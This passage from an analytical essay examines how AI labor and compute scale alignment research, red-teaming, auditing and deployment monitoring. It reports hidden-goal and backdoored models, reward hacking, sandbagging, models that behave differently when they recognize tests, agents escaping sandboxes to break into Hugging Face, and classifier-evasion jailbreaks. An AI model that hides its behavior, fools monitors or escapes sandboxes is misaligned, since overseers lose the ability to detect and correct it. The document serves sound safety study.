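The most doubtful part is whether output keeps rising with more compute. Across the ten August runs, the agents' scores reached about 80% of their final level in the first quarter of the run. In the week-long search on the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents found the winning method with 80 hours left and none of the 112 later submissions beat it, so nearly half the budget produced no improvement. Higher leaderboard scores may also overstate how much better a method is. On prompt injection, the winner improved the Petri score by 6.6 points,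 but a method from the middle of the leaderboard improved it by 6.2. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they leave open whether Petri gains flatten as leaderboard scores rise.

A funder who spent ten times as much on one failure would therefore get much less than ten times the progress. The money would be better spent on ten different failures, or on more kinds of model. But every new failure needs its own benchmarks, which people have to choose and check. Compute can buy the search for fixes once a good measure exists, but the supply of good measures is still limited by human labor.

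### Designing the measures

Both studies reach much the same conclusion. Wen and colleagues write that the key bottleneck is shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting (learning the quirks of a particular test).

The week-long searches show that such a design has to anticipate methods that score well by making the model refuse more. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6. Another method reached 48, the highest score in the search, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejections in that search, 69 involved this problem. The researchers had set up the check in advance, knowing that refusing more is the easiest way to look safe, and without it the agents would have delivered a less helpful model with a high score.

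Chen and colleagues point out that some failures can't be measured yet because they are very rare, or so new that no benchmark exists. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing a single repair could take far longer than the half hour of training that let the August agents try so many ideas. There is also research that no automatic score can judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Chen and colleagues cite, argues that people's own mistakes could let an agent's errors through in such research.

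*Alignment is not solved* is more optimistic about how much alignment work can already be measured. It lists PGR as a measure for several problems in supervising stronger models, automated audits as a measure of production models' alignment, and automated red-teaming as a test of methods for controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. Where no metric exists, it suggests that people write a scoring guide, let agents optimize against it, and revise it until it is hard to cheat. That would widen the range of work agents can do, but each revision takes skilled people's time.

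Agents might also design the measures. Encouragingly, the agents in Arcadia's backdoor run replaced a useless test with better ones without being asked. Li and colleagues, at Meta and several universities, tried this more systematically by having an agent build benchmarks for other research agents. Working alone, it built one so easy that Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement. When asked in one sentence for a benchmark on judging replies to peer reviewers, it built one on which Opus 5 scored 83. With a detailed specification and selected source material, it built one on which Opus 5 scored 66. The unaided agent made only one attempt, on a subject it chose itself, so part of the difference may come from the subject.

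Even a small human contribution could help. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, an agent was building a benchmark about hidden bugs in training code. It had stalled after five rounds, and the model it was testing still scored above 92. The researchers then split the run in two and gave one half three instructions: make the task last several hours, use complete source files, and grade the repaired code by what it does. The model's score fell to 64 in that half and only to 88 in the other.

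## Red-teaming and auditing: buying a larger search for failures

AI agents can repair a failure only after people have found a good way to measure it. Searching for new failures needs less preparation. An AI attacker or auditor tries many situations, and a thousand attempts can run at once because none depends on another. When an attempt succeeds, a person or program can often confirm the failure by running the same situation again. A larger search is also more likely to catch rare failures.

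Anthropic similarly says it automates its audits because a capable model can behave in far more ways than researchers could test by hand.

### How Petri runs an audit

Petri, the tool that scored several of the alignment experiments, is open-source software that Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An audit goes through four steps:

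1. A person writes a scenario in a few sentences, for example one in which the model learns private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing.
2. An auditor model turns the scenario into a conversation, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools.
3. The target, which is the model under test, responds over many turns.
4. A judge model reads the finished transcript and scores it for traits such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse.

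Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a full round of testing with 181 scenarios. Two auditor models each ran every scenario once, which produced 362 transcripts per target model. Three judge models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores. Anthropic does not report the cost. If a transcript and its three scores cost $2, the round would cost about $720 per target. Paying one person $150 an hour to read each transcript once, at ten minutes apiece, would cost about $9,000.

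The round revealed differences between the models that could easily have gone unnoticed in a handful of conversations. Grok 4, for instance, was the most likely of the models compared to take unrequested actions and then misrepresent them when questioned.

People still do much of the work of writing scenarios. When writing them, Anthropic's researchers spend most of their time thinking up situations. They then try drafts on a few models and read the transcripts to see whether the auditor did what they intended. They can run the same 181 scenarios ten times as often with little extra work, but writing ten times as many would take much more of their time.

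In May 2026, Petri's third version came out and Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The new version works with Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behavior in depth. Outside evaluators use Petri too, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests on four models, each of which acted as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company.

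### Finding behavior that a model hides

An audit is harder when the model has learned to conceal the problem. Anthropic trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged teams of human researchers to find it. In 2025, it gave the same challenge to an AI investigator. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the investigator succeeded in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

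Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or holding a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At an hour each, these 11,648 investigations would take one person almost six working years.

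The investigator found the hidden behavior about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools raised this to just over 50%. They used another model to write many varied prompts for the target and returned all the answers at once. The scoring was generous because the investigator could name up to ten suspected behaviors and succeeded if any of them was right. A real auditor would have no answer key and would have to follow up on every suspicion.

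The investigator easily found flattery, which appeared in nearly every reply, but often missed behavior that depended on context. One model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but enthusiastic praise and treated everyone else normally. The investigator discovered this by using a tool that had the model write messages as typical users, some of whom said they worked at Anthropic. Another model subtly argued against regulating AI. The investigator's success rate on one version of that model rose from 0% to 88% with a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words.

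Some failures came from the investigator's own judgment. It often used a good tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. It also followed false leads, and sometimes saw the hidden behavior without recognizing its importance. More runs would help if some happened to use the tool more, but they could also produce more false leads.

Audits also succeeded more often on models that had learned their behavior from synthetic documents than on those that had learned it from example conversations. An auditor of a commercial model usually doesn't know how a hidden flaw would have arisen, and so can't tell which success rate applies.

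### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares people and AI at finding security weaknesses, and includes what each costs. The researchers asked ten security professionals to search a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines, and ran ARTEMIS, an AI system they had built, on the same network. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents, and a separate component checks their findings before submission.

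Lin and colleagues scored up to ten hours of work, giving more points for serious weaknesses and for those that took skill to find and exploit. One version of ARTEMIS used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of models:

| Searcher | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score | Rank | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111 | 1 | $60 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95 | 2 | $59 |
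| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53 | 7 | $18 |
| Average professional | 7.1 | 6.9 | 61 | – | $60 |

The version that beat nine of the ten professionals therefore cost about as much per hour as they did. The $18 version did slightly worse than the average professional, and almost half of its findings were wrong.

At these rates, the search alone cost about $30 per valid finding with the GPT-5 version, $66 with the mixed version and $87 with a professional. If a $60-an-hour specialist also needed an hour to check each submission, the costs would be about $140, $139 and $149, and the GPT-5 version would no longer be much cheaper than the others. The professionals in the study actually received a flat $2,000 each, which would raise their cost to about $290 per valid finding before checking.

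The experiment also saved little human time. A member of the research team watched every agent session, ready to stop it, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. Operators may relax these precautions as they come to trust the systems, but until then each hour of automated search on a live network takes at least an hour of someone's attention.

ARTEMIS had different strengths from the professionals. It worked on several leads at once, with up to eight agents running in parallel, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. It handled graphical interfaces badly and missed a serious weakness that eight of the ten professionals found. But it found one on an old server whose web page modern browsers refused to load, where the professionals had given up. Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses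 it had missed, and it found each of them at least once, which suggests that its main limitation was noticing what to look for.

The professionals also differed a great deal from one another. Together they found 49 distinct weaknesses, about seven times as many as the average person found alone, and most of them found only two of the same ones. This is a good argument for a larger search, provided the additional searchers look in different places. The findings of ten copies of one AI system might overlap much more, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

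Professional tests usually last one or two weeks, which would favor people if agents run out of ideas sooner. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. On the other hand, ARTEMIS ran on models from 2025, and far more capable ones now exist. Human and automated attempts are hard to compare by number, because a person may think for an hour before making one attempt, while an automated attempt may differ only slightly from the last.

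### Who sorts the findings?

Cheaper searches for failures create more work for the people who confirm and fix what they find. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which GPT-5 caught about 98% of the reward hacking in agents' logs, but the AI auditors produced about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Reviewing those 5,000 alarms at ten minutes each would take a person more than 830 hours, including 500 hours on false alarms.

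False alarms become a bigger problem as failures become rarer. Suppose a judge model reads 100,000 logs, catches 98% of the cheating and wrongly flags 3% of the honest logs. If 2% of the logs contain cheating, the judge raises 1,960 real alarms and 2,940 false ones. If only 0.1% contain cheating, it raises 98 real alarms and 2,997 false ones. Reviewers then have to read an average of more than 30 flagged logs to confirm one failure, so finding each remaining failure takes more human work as a model becomes safer.

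Reviewers who hurry may also dismiss real failures. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that invited cheating. Several transcripts flagged by the automatic grader looked like grading mistakes because the model's account of its solution seemed honest. Closer inspection showed that the grader was right, because the numbers the model described differed from those in its code.

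After a software weakness is confirmed, someone still has to write and install a patch. Lin and colleagues sorted the findings with the university's IT staff, who fixed all of them before publication. That workload was manageable with one network and about a dozen searchers.

Large investigations also have to use AI for the sorting. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's inquiry into a hack that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents left behind about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A person reading at normal speed would need about 50 hours for each million tokens. METR instead spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, and OpenAI had to raise METR's usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. This produced a thorough report in a reasonable time, but METR said the analysis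 agents were often unreliable and still had doubts about their findings.

### What a clean result proves

A search that finds a failure proves that the failure exists. A search that finds nothing gives only an upper limit on how common failures are. If a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*)

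If each trial independently fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean trials is therefore about 3/*n*. For example, if all 362 of Petri's transcripts were clean, the bound would be about 1 in 120.

Supporting stronger claims soon takes more trials than people could run. The table compares AI trials at $1 each with human trials that take half an hour of a $150-an-hour person:

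| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Cost with AI | Cost with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | $300 | $22,500 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $30,000 | $2.25 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | $3 million | $225 million |

The trials in the last row would take 1.5 million human hours, or about 750 people working for a year. If one trial found a failure, supporting the same claim would take about 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million.

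Many failures of current models are common enough to show up in a much smaller search. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success each appeared in about 2% of them. A failure that common would almost certainly appear in 300 realistic trials. Millions of trials are useful when a failure is so harmful that even a very low rate would be unacceptable, or when people use a model so often that rare failures still happen every day.

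Researchers can sometimes extrapolate instead of running every trial. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Anthropic researchers used small sets of test data to predict whether a risk would appear after release. They estimated each test prompt's probability of causing bad behavior, then measured how the highest probability rose with the number of prompts. Extrapolating takes far fewer trials, but the forecast is right only if the pattern continues beyond the data.

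### Tests that resemble one another

The 3/*n* rule applies only when trials are independent. Suppose a team produces its 3 million transcripts from Petri's 181 scenarios, with about 16,600 versions of each. If the model reacts the same way to every version of a scenario, the team has only 181 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 1 in 60.

Most cases fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials by dividing the actual number by:

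1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of trials in each group and *r* is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. Even with a correlation of 0.01, the 3 million transcripts count as roughly 18,000 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from one in a million to about 1 in 6,000, and the team would have done better to pay for more scenarios.

The trials must also resemble real use. The model in *AuditBench* that flattered only Anthropic's researchers could pass 3 million tests that included no such researcher and still flatter the first one it met. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores in Petri mean little, because they depend on how many scenarios invite a given behavior. An audit's failure rate therefore applies only to its own set of scenarios, and auditors need separate evidence about how often similar situations come up in real use.

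Compute can help make tests more varied. In a method that Anthropic calls abstractive red-teaming, an AI searches for whole categories of requests, rather than single prompts, that lead a model to misbehave. Auditors can also have several models write the test scenarios, but models trained on similar text may share blind spots.

### Judges that make mistakes

If a judge model misses failures, the upper bound is too low. If it catches a share *s* of them at random, the bound becomes 3/(*sn*). In the study that OpenTools describes, AI auditors caught 71% to 81% of sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than one can). At 71%, supporting the one-in-a-million claim would take about 4.2 million trials instead of 3 million, which would add about $1.2 million at $1 per trial.

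Collecting more transcripts or having the judge read them twice can make up for random misses, but neither helps if the judge never recognizes a certain kind of deception. Petri uses judges from three companies, which offers some protection as long as they don't all make the same mistake. The sandbagging figures also come entirely from synthetic examples, which may be easier to spot than a capable model's real attempts.

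Reviewers have to rule out false alarms before they can call a result clean. At the 3% rate in the earlier example, 3 million honest transcripts would produce 90,000 false alarms. Spending ten minutes on each would take 15,000 hours and cost $2.25 million at $150 an hour, nearly as much as the trials themselves. Supporting a claim of a very low failure rate is therefore practical only with a far more accurate judge, or with automatic checks that settle most of the alarms.

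### Models that recognize tests

The rule fails most seriously if the model behaves differently in tests than in use. A model might fail in one of every 1,000 real tasks but recognize 99% of tests and never fail in those. Its failure rate in an audit would then be one in 100,000, which is 100 times too low. If it recognized every test, the audit would reveal no failures.

Models have been fairly good at telling tests from real use for some time. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models to sort test transcripts from real ones. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), the best result in that study was 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it reached 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. *EvalDetectBench* updates the study for current models and corrects for a possible confound, the identity of the model that generated each transcript.

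Alignment tests may be especially easy to recognize. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026), a study for METR, used AI investigators to explore 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. They often notice that the environment looks fake or that the task is a honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave.

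Both kinds are tests, so this result does not measure how well models distinguish tests from real use. The result still matters because a model could behave well whenever it recognized an alignment test and show its full ability everywhere else. High capability scores would then not be evidence that it behaved naturally in the alignment tests. Running more trials in the same fake-looking environment would not help, because every transcript would contain the same clues that it was a test.

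Recognizing a test often affects what a model does. According to cheema, test awareness shaped Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. peralice tested Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, on a honeypot task. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice ran these tests within a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

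Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did better in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying only that a task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating a purpose for it changed the success rate substantially, and a false purpose had the opposite effect from the correct one. This may explain peralice's result, because the added sentence hinted at what the benchmark measured. So an auditor who learns that a model recognized a test still doesn't know whether the result is too good or too bad.

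*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside organization that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluations were unreliable. Buying more transcripts would not have made them reliable.

More realistic tests might make models less likely to suspect that they are being tested. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and its researchers revised the scenarios by hand. Together these changes cut Claude models' test awareness by a median of 47%, compared with 37% for the classifier alone and 22% for the revised scenarios alone. But the honeypots had become so subtle that some models didn't notice them, so a lower rate of misbehavior could simply mean that a model had overlooked the opportunity to misbehave. Some clues also can't be removed, because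 a test of whether a model abuses unusual authority has to give it that authority, which may itself look suspicious.

Evaluators can avoid many of the fake details by testing inside real systems. Dish, an add-on for Petri 3.0, runs audits with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in actual products. *AutoHoney*, a project at Google DeepMind, automatically builds honeypots into production codebases. *AutoHoney* reports that models usually misbehave less when they recognize the test, although some still misbehave. The tested models had received conflicting goals in advance, so the reported rates of misbehavior do not apply to ordinary use.

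Companies can also rely less on tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed evaluations for known risks, alongside simulated deployment, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and use. Data from real use would not contain the artificial clues found in tests, but companies can collect it only after the model has had a chance to cause harm.

### Dividing the work of an audit

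Since AI can run and score far more conversations than people can judge, auditors need to decide which activities to hand over. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, propose sorting the activities of an audit into three groups: those that AI does by itself, those where it assists a person, and those reserved for people. They developed the scheme from earlier research and from 15 meetings with three specialists who audit AI for online shopping. In their system, the work is divided as follows:

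| Activity | What AI does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Suggests scenarios | What to test and how to continue |
| Assessing replies | Flags possible failures | What counts as a failure |
| Reporting | Drafts a report | What to submit |
| Combining reports | Builds a dashboard | Which findings need action |

Park and colleagues tested this on shopping assistants with 71 auditors, each of whom worked both with and without the AI's help. With that help, the average share of attempts that exposed a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and auditors explored a wider range of approaches. The AI's suggestions also influenced what auditors tried next, and sometimes narrowed it.

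Auditors frequently accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with few changes, so work that was meant to be AI-assisted became nearly automatic. A company that relies on human judgment at this step could check for this problem by planting some wrong assessments and counting how many its auditors correct.

The same division of work may not suit every safety audit, because what counts as a failure on a shopping site depends on details such as a product's condition and price. In an audit for deception or sabotage, AI could reasonably run the scenarios, score the results first, and help people write new scenarios and investigate doubtful transcripts. People would still choose the risks and judge whether the tests resembled real use closely enough to support a claim about it.

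Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who would have to act on such audits. The interviewees wanted to know which areas an audit had covered, how it had produced each finding, and whether a successful attack still worked after a fix. They also saw the auditing agents as systems that someone would have to maintain and evaluate.

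## Monitoring AI systems in use

Oversight of a model in use has to continue for as long as people use it, unlike an audit, which ends when the auditors hand in their report. A company can therefore either have people check a small sample of what the model does or pay for an AI to check everything.

### AI feedback in place of human labels

AI first took over this kind of judgment on a large scale in training. Developers had been teaching chatbots to behave well through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid workers compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one. A preference model learns from these labels to predict which replies people prefer, and the chatbot then learns to write replies that the preference model scores highly. This method typically requires tens of thousands of human labels.

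In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a language model instead of people to label replies for harm. A chatbot first answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticized each answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. A new model trained on the rewritten answers then produced pairs of replies, and an AI chose the less harmful reply in each pair according to a principle drawn at random from a list.

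People still wrote the 16 principles, 42,496 of the provocative prompts, and some worked examples. They also made all 135,296 comparisons of which reply was more helpful. AI wrote another 140,335 prompts and made all 182,831 comparisons of which reply was less harmful. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels.

Written principles were also easier to change than human labels. Anthropic's earlier labelers had often preferred evasive replies, and correcting that with human feedback would have meant collecting new labels. When the new models became preachy, Bai and colleagues could rewrite some of the principles to discourage it.

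Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that a label cost about $0.06 from an AI and $0.67 from a person. At those prices, Anthropic's comparisons about harm would have cost about $11,000 with AI and $122,000 with people. The estimate excludes the cost of training the workers and setting up the AI. In their experiments, human evaluators liked summaries from models trained on AI feedback as much as those from models trained on human feedback. They rated 88% of a chatbot's replies harmless after training on AI feedback, compared with 76% after training on human feedback.

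The price gap has since widened. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates that, as of 2026, a human label costs from $1 to more than $10 and an AI label costs less than one cent. But it describes AI labels as having little noise and a lot of bias. Buying more AI labels does not remove that bias, and the textbook predicts that larger projects will eventually add human feedback.

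### What a monitor reads and costs

After a model's release, a monitor can read the user's messages and the model's replies. If the model works as an agent, the monitor can also read its commands and written reasoning. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the monitor's findings can trigger an automatic safeguard or human review.

Having one model read everything another does could double the cost if the monitor is as capable as the model it watches, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Smaller monitors cost less. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first set of classifiers, trained to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, added 23.7% to computing costs. A newer version adds about 1%.

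*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Hoagy Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic achieved this. The old system read requests and replies separately, so attackers could have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" and produce a reply that looked harmless by itself. Anthropic first replaced it with a single classifier that read both sides of the conversation, which was harder to fool but used 50% more compute.

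They then split the work between two classifiers. A cheap one reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. If the first costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a fraction *f*, the average cost is:

*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

The first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second, better one, and passed on about 10% of exchanges to it. The average cost per exchange was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the cost of running the second classifier on every exchange. Newer models and engineering improvements reduced the cost further.

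In the final version, the team replaced the first classifier with a probe, a very small classifier that reads a model's activations, which are the internal numbers the model computes as it processes and generates text. Since the model computes these anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. The team estimates that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. With *c*₁ close to zero and 5.5% of exchanges passed on, the average compute used fell by another factor of eight.

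| System | Cost relative to the old one | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 28% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 |

The last three systems had too few serious jailbreaks to show which is the most secure, but compute use fell roughly 40-fold with no sign of weaker protection. Testing the final system still took about 1,700 hours of human red-teaming.

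Google also uses probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, using a probe, with a language model only for uncertain cases, produced fewer errors than using the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team redesigned them, and the new designs did little to stop attackers who adapted to them. AI labor can improve monitors as well as operate them. The team had some early success using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which AI writes and improves programs, to search for better probe designs.

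Companies often pair probes with language models because probes alone are generally less accurate, as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to save money, in which Anthropic asks Claude itself after each reply whether the conversation looks harmful. A separate monitor would have to read the conversation from the beginning, but Claude has already processed it, so the check adds only a short instruction and a few tokens for the answer.

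On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI, so they don't count harm that both missed. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. It is a less natural choice for detecting misbehavior by Claude, because the model would be reporting on itself.

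### How many people it takes to read the alerts

Suppose a company's model handles ten million sessions a day and its monitor flags 0.1% of them, or 10,000. If a person needs five minutes to review each one, reviewing them all takes about 833 hours a day, the work of 104 full-time reviewers. At $60 an hour, they would cost $50,000 a day. If traffic grew tenfold, the company would need about 1,040 reviewers.

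A second AI filter can read each alert more carefully before a person sees it. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 daily alerts are real, and the filter passes on 95% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. People then receive 475 real alerts and 950 false ones, which takes 15 reviewers instead of 104. But the filter also discards 25 real alerts a day, about 9,000 a year.

The company could use some of the saved time to make its first monitor more sensitive. Suppose there are really 625 harmful sessions a day, so the first monitor misses 125 of them. If it flagged 0.5% of sessions instead of 0.1%, it might catch 95% of the harmful ones instead of 80%:

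| Setup | Alerts people read | Reviewers | Harmful sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor only | 10,000 | 104 | 125 |
| First monitor and second filter | 1,425 | 15 | 150 |
| More sensitive monitor and second filter | 5,500 | 57 | 61 |

The third setup misses about half as many harmful sessions as the first and needs about half the staff. This calculation assumes that the second filter judges the additional alerts equally well, though they may be harder to judge. Two filters also work better together if they make different mistakes. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier disagreed about how suspicious a conversation was more often than two classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier blocked more attacks.

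Self-assessment would also need to sort conversations by priority, because a 1% false-positive rate on ten million sessions a day produces about 100,000 false alerts, enough to occupy more than 1,000 reviewers. Claude therefore gives each conversation a priority score so that people can review the most serious cases first.

A company can also let the monitor block replies without human review. In a month-long trial on real traffic, Anthropic's newer classifiers refused 0.05% of queries, which would be 5,000 a day in the example. A company can expand this kind of monitoring almost without limit by adding compute, but when the monitor makes mistakes, users with harmless questions don't get answers.

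### What OpenAI's monitoring covered

OpenAI has published figures on how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. Its most capable model at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, monitored all but about 0.1% of the traffic, reading each agent's full conversation, including commands and written reasoning. It passed the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. IT Brief Australia reports that in five months the system read tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity.

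If there were 30 million sessions in total, the monitor raised about one alert per 30,000. Reading every alert, at five minutes each, would have taken only 83 hours. A public product would probably produce more alerts, because some users would try to misuse it.

It is harder to know how much the monitor missed. The monitor caught everything employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they notice. It also read sessions after the fact, so it could not prevent any action.

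Coverage of coding sessions is also weak evidence of how well agents running elsewhere are monitored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, the incident that METR later investigated. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report, which concluded that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The system was not running at the time. OpenAI reached that conclusion in hindsight, but if it is right, the company could have gotten the warning by using compute in a way it already knew.

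Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing figures on how well companies oversee their agents' actions and how they divide their compute. This would make monitoring coverage easier to compare, but outsiders would still need to check how well the monitors work.

### Spending more on the most dangerous actions

A company that pays for expensive safety measures risks losing customers to one that doesn't. It could limit this risk by using the expensive measures only where a mistake could be catastrophic. Suppose an action costs 100 times the normal amount when several strong monitors check it and perhaps a specially vetted model carries it out. If 0.1% of actions are handled this way, the company's total cost rises by 0.001 × 99, or about 10%.

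The calculation assumes that the company knows which actions are dangerous. In practice it pays for every action its detector flags, including the false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of actions are dangerous and the detector catches 95% of them:

| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | Share of all actions treated | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.095% | 9% |
| 0.05% | 0.145% | 14% |
| 1% | 1.09% | 108% |

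Anthropic's weapons classifiers refuse only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which puts them close to the second row. Self-assessment has the third row's false-positive rate, which would more than double the company's costs. In every row, 5% of the dangerous actions receive only the normal treatment, which amounts to 500 a day when there are ten million actions a day in total.

Detectors sometimes make crude mistakes. In June 2026, the question "What is protein?" made Claude Fable 5's safeguards switch the user to another model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic soon fixed that case, but it knowingly accepts some false alarms. It says it gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than earlier models, which catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Cybersecurity is especially difficult because someone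 repairing a system and someone attacking it may ask for the same thing.

Some dangerous work also has no step that is dangerous on its own. In one attack on Anthropic's older classifiers, the user split a harmful question across several functions in a program and asked the model to put it back together. A detector that judged each piece separately would have found nothing that justified using more compute.

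Companies can avoid some of these problems if they select actions based on what an agent can access rather than what it appears to intend. For example, they could apply the expensive treatment to every action that changes a production database or releases code, and give most agents no such access. People have to design those restrictions, but they don't have to repeat that work for each action. The approach works only if agents can't bypass the restrictions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped the sandboxes (isolated computing environments) in which OpenAI was running them.

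### Turning internal activity into text

Monitors that read only text may become less useful as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Paying for more reading would not help if the text doesn't contain the evidence.

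Probes avoid that problem, but researchers choose in advance what each one detects. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), for example, describes probes that detect reward hacking as it happens. Goodfire sells tools for examining models, so it has an interest in the result.

Other tools translate a model's activations into ordinary language, which could reveal something nobody had thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation in writing, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both copies score higher when the reconstruction is more accurate. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed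 it was being tested but didn't say so.

This training doesn't directly reward a description for being true. A description could be partly false and still help the second copy reconstruct the activation, which is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings with other methods. The descriptions also take much more compute than a probe, because a full copy of the model has to write each one. A company would probably use them only for conversations that a monitor using less compute had already flagged.

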